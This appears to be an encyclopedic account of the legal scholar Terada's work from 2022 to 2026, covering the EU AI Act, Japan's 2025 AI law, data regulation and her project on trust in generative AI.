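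## Hitotsubashi University, generative AI and Japan's AI rules, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Terada moved from ICU to Hitotsubashi, where she had earned her first degree and doctorate, and became a professor at its centre for social data science. The university opened a faculty and a graduate school in that subject in April 2023. Terada's profile dates her post at the graduate school from March 2024, while KAKEN lists it from fiscal 2023, which ended on 31 March 2024, so the two dates are consistent.

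Terada teaches undergraduate courses on the ethics and law of data science and on administrative law and data science, as well as a graduate course on technology and law. On her Hitotsubashi faculty page, she describes law as a discipline that uses natural language to shape the world. She wants to explore what data science can contribute to public administration, legislation and the courts.

Terada began her new post with a stay abroad, as a visiting fellow at Saarland University's Institute of Legal Informatics from September 2022 to March 2023. It was her third fellowship there. Her project "International Comparative Study on Advanced Technology and Regulatory Administration" ran from fiscal 2022 to 2024. It was funded through a KAKENHI scheme under which researchers are expected to spend at least six months with colleagues abroad, so the Saarland stay was probably part of the project.

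### Requests that work like orders

In October 2022 Terada wrote comments on the draft EU AI Act for a study group at the communications ministry. She had recommended soft law for AI since 2019, mainly because the technology was still changing. In these comments she added a reason specific to Japan, where official requests and voluntary restraint are so effective that soft law has often worked like hard law. She wanted Japan to make this point more strongly to Europeans, though she expected them to find it hard to understand. She also warned that stricter regulation might go too far in Japan. She may have thought that companies that already follow requests would respond to penalties by giving up lawful uses of AI as well.

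The pandemic is an obvious test of this claim. Terada compared the Japanese and German responses in a 2024 article with Christian Geminn and Tomohiko Tatsumi. In spring 2020 the Japanese authorities asked people to stay at home and businesses to close, with almost no penalties for refusing. Most complied, but some pachinko parlours stayed open even after prefectures published their names. In February 2021 the Diet introduced fines for businesses that defied an order to close or shorten their hours.

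Under the Administrative Procedure Act, following an official's request is voluntary, and officials may not punish a refusal. But a company that feels it has no choice is as burdened as it would be by an order, without the hearing that might come with one, and it will usually find the request hard to challenge in court. This is a serious problem for Terada's position, because she describes public law as a limit on official power. Her comments are brief notes and do not address it.

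It is also unclear whether the method would work on foreign companies. Shishido raised this doubt about internet companies in 2013, and most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

### AI inside the government

Terada's international project covered how the state uses technology as well as how it regulates it. Its publications include papers with Itakura on digital government in Germany and the EU, and a short article on how local authorities should approach AI.

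Terada also lectured in Taiwan in October 2024 on COCOA, the contact-tracing app of Japan's health ministry, according to *トラスト可能な生成AIと法制度およびAIガバナンス体制の構築の研究*, her report to a research funder. From September 2020 the Android version did not warn users who had been near an infected person, and the ministry announced the fault only in February 2021. The ministry's inquiry found that its staff knew too little about developing and running apps. Terada had argued in her 2020 book that new regulators would need more expert civil servants, and the COCOA failure suggests that existing ministries need them just as much.

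In 2024 the journal *行政法研究* published her article on the role of administrative law in Japan's digital reform. Administrative law requires authorities to give reasons when they reject an application. If a city allocates nursery places with software that applies a published points system, an official can tell parents why their child did not get a place. If the software has learned its criteria from past decisions, the official may have no reason to give. The duty to give reasons therefore limits which software the city can use, even without a special law on AI.

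Terada worked on similar questions in a larger group led by Shishido. According to KAKEN's *Research on Transaction between Law and Politics over "Public" in the Digital Era*, the project had a budget of 41.99 million yen and ran from April 2022 to March 2026. It covered automated official decisions, fake news and co-regulation.

### Large language models and the EU AI Act

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nineteen months after the European Commission published its draft AI Act. The draft classified an AI system by its intended purpose, such as choosing job applicants. A large language model has no single purpose, because one company can build a homework helper on it and another a recruitment tool. In 2023 Terada and Itakura wrote a five-page paper on how the EU planned to regulate services built on such models.

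It is hard to decide who should be responsible, because the company that offers the recruitment tool knows its purpose but cannot inspect the model's training data, and the developer who knows that data may never hear of the tool.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in May 2024, imposes duties on both. It keeps the four levels of risk for AI systems and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The maximum fines rose slightly from the draft, to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI規則の概要* (2024) by the Mission of Japan to the EU.

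The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems met more resistance, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. According to *ARC Watching* (2026), the bulletin of a Japanese research firm, it did so out of consideration for large technology companies and the US government, which objected that strict rules would hold back innovation. Terada had correctly told the study group in 2022 that the EU's direction was partly political.

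Her main question then was who would decide which risk level applied. If the Commission left this to the member states, she wrote, the rules could differ in substance from country to country. She wondered whether the states would create new AI review boards or data protection authorities might take on the work.

In the final Act, an annex lists the high-risk uses, and the Commission can amend it. A company can conclude that its product is an exception, but must document why. Each country chooses its supervisors, within limits. For high-risk AI in policing, for instance, it must use its data protection authority or a similarly independent body. The German government proposed giving the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications. Terada's worry about differences between countries therefore still applies to supervision, though less to classification.

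Data protection authorities had acted on generative AI before the Act. In March 2023 Italy's authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. In June Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, about collecting sensitive data. In early 2025 Terada and Itakura analysed an opinion by the EU's data protection board on using personal data to develop AI models. They also examined how companies' security measures would change if the Japanese commission could impose financial penalties, as was then under discussion. Giving the existing commission new powers would avoid much of the work of creating an AI regulator, but it would be less useful where AI causes harm without misusing personal data, for example by giving dangerous medical advice.

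### The code of practice

The Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Itakura and Terada (2025), in *欧州汎用AI行動規範第二草案(Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice)の検討と示唆*, examined the second draft for lessons Japan could use in its own AI legislation and subsequent practice.

Expert working groups wrote the code in public stages. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and collected comments from the public and model developers. The EU's AI Board, which represents the member states, and a working group of the European Parliament also discussed it. The second draft followed on 19 December, the third in March 2025 and the final version in July.

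Signing the code is voluntary, but signing and following it is a simple way for a developer to show that it meets the Act's binding duties. A developer that refuses to sign must show this by other means. This arrangement resembles the co-regulation in German youth protection that Terada described in 2020.

Japan could easily copy the way the EU drafted the code, with open working groups and several rounds of comment. That would also address Terada's earlier criticism that a narrow circle of people shapes Japanese reforms. It would be harder to reproduce the code's effect, which depends on the duties and fines in the EU's AI Act.

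### The Brussels effect

The American law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules shape conduct in the rest of the world. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper than making two versions of a product, and governments may copy EU law. The subject attracted much interest in Japan, where the University of Tokyo held five webinars between December 2024 and July 2025 on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU's AI Act.

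In February 2025 Terada and Itakura presented a paper on the Brussels effect in AI, the progress of Japan's own rules and the consequences for industry. Terada had asked in 2022 whether companies could make one version of their AI for the EU and another for everywhere else. That probably depends on the rule. A recruitment service can add human review only for its European customers, but a developer cannot so easily train a second large model on different data. EU rules on training are therefore more likely to affect the model that Japanese customers use.

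In her 2022 comments, Terada urged Japan not simply to wait for this to happen but to put its views to the Council of Europe while the talks were still going on. She thought the EU was not a single bloc and that Japan should approach it through several channels. If Japan passed a law, it would have to explain to the EU that the thinking behind it was completely different from the EU's, including on how far people accept facial recognition.

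Terada was more willing to borrow from the EU on data regulation. In *欧州データ空間（European Data Space）戦略にみるEUデータ主権強化の法的側面と課題からみる日本への示唆*, a 2025 conference paper, she and Itakura recommend several parts of EU law to Japan. One is a rule in the Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, that gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A farmer with a connected tractor, for example, can demand its data and pass them to an independent repairer.

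The two authors argue that large Japanese companies keep such data to themselves, which shuts out smaller firms and start-ups. They suggest standard contracts and help with protecting trade secrets. They also want Japan to consider a statutory right of access to particular kinds of data, designed together with competition law. Such a right would go further than the economy ministry's 2018 guidelines on data contracts, which are soft law. Manufacturers may collect less data if they have to share it, but limiting the right to particular kinds of data would reduce that risk.

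They also propose that Japan certify data intermediaries, the businesses that pass data between holders and users, so that people trust them more. These businesses might have to notify users or report to the authorities before sending data abroad. The proposal is modelled on the EU's Data Governance Act. In 2023 Terada and Itakura studied the European Data Innovation Board, which the Act created as a liaison body like BEREC, and in 2024 Terada wrote a long article about the Act. The conference paper does not name a Japanese body to do the certifying, which is surprising given the thesis of her 2020 book.

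The GDPR lets people move their data from one service to another, but critics say it does not make the format clear enough. Terada and Itakura do not recommend copying everything as it stands, and conclude that Japan should think through how such a right would work in practice before acting.

Their best evidence that following the EU can bring benefits concerns data protection. Japan extended its rules to universities and public bodies, and in 2023 the two sides announced plans to widen their arrangement for free data flows accordingly. They also write that Japan set up the Personal Information Protection Commission under the influence of the GDPR's application, but this example is weaker because the commission opened more than two years before the GDPR applied. The EU's draft had been public since 2012, so it may still have had some influence.

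### Japan's AI law of 2025

In February 2024 a group in Japan's ruling party proposed binding rules for the largest AI models. In December 2024 Terada spoke at a conference in Hiroshima about Japan's AI rules and how to combine soft and hard law as technology develops. She also took part in a session comparing AI and security rules in Japan, the EU, China and the United States. Her article that month in *一橋ビジネスレビュー*, a business journal, compared how Japan and the EU were promoting AI and digitalisation.

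By then the government was moving away from strict rules. In February 2025 a study group recommended that Japan rely mainly on existing statutes and guidelines, and in May the Diet passed an AI law. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in a newsletter for companies, says that only Article 7 of the law's 28 articles is in substance addressed to businesses. That article requires them to cooperate with government measures, and the law contains no penalties.

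The law has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. The government must investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. It adopted general guidelines in December 2025 and updated a more detailed set for businesses in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume they can ignore the guidelines, because these documents set the standard of conduct in practice. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, published by the American research institute NBR, likewise notes that people sometimes mistake Japan's approach for a "hands-off" one.

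This is close to the transitional approach that Terada has recommended since 2019. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to keep the system, including the AI law, under constant review.

The law is much further from Terada's views on organisation. She called for an independent regulator in 2019, but the law puts policy under an AI Strategy Headquarters, a body chaired by the prime minister and made up of all the ministers. It promotes AI and also adopts the guidelines meant to keep AI safe. One argument for a cabinet body is that it can coordinate all the ministries, and another is that it avoids the constitutional doubts about independent commissions.

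Japan also opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, which Terada discussed in talks that year. The institute develops methods for testing AI and publishes guidance, so it offers the expertise that she finds lacking in ministries, but it cannot give orders to companies.

Since December 2025, Japan's Fair Trade Commission, an independent regulator, has enforced a statute on smartphone software. It could use the statute against a dominant search engine that unfairly puts its own AI products at the top of its results. The government was therefore willing to use binding law and an independent regulator where it saw a few companies controlling a market, but it has not yet done so for AI safety.

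### Trust in generative AI

Since late 2024, Terada has led a project on trust in generative AI, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, in which she has returned to the question of a new body. One aim is to consider an organisation that would assess the risks of generative AI, and the legal framework it would need. The project also plans to produce a checklist for users and ways of teaching them to judge AI answers critically.

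Terada divided the work among three groups. Her own group is studying services that would sit between a user and an AI model, check the model's answers and tell the user how much to trust them. A legal group under Takehiro Ohya of Keio University is examining who should be liable for a wrong answer, and what counts as a correct answer. A checking service would make liability harder to settle, because a user who loses money after it approves a false answer could blame either the service or the model's developer. A third group will survey the public and report what people would accept.

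The survey was still at the design stage during the first six months. Terada invited the South Korean law professor Son Hyeong-seop to two meetings in November 2024, and in February 2025 they held a conference in Busan on AI, disinformation and elections. She concluded from the Korean experience that legislators need to respond quickly. South Korea, for instance, had banned deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election. A legislature can pass such a narrow rule against a visible harm quickly, without deciding how to regulate AI in general.

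Other meetings dealt with data in bankruptcy and China's digital currency, which are not closely related to trust in generative AI. The report for that period lists no refereed papers or prizes. Its priorities for the following year include the survey, policy proposals and closer cooperation with Germany.

As of 2026, KAKEN lists Terada as a professor at Hitotsubashi's Graduate School of Social Data Science. She is also a member of a new project under Shishido on digital innovation and "personalized law", which is due to run until fiscal 2029. Personalized law is the idea that data could be used to set different legal rules for different people, such as a lower speed limit for a driver with a record of accidents.
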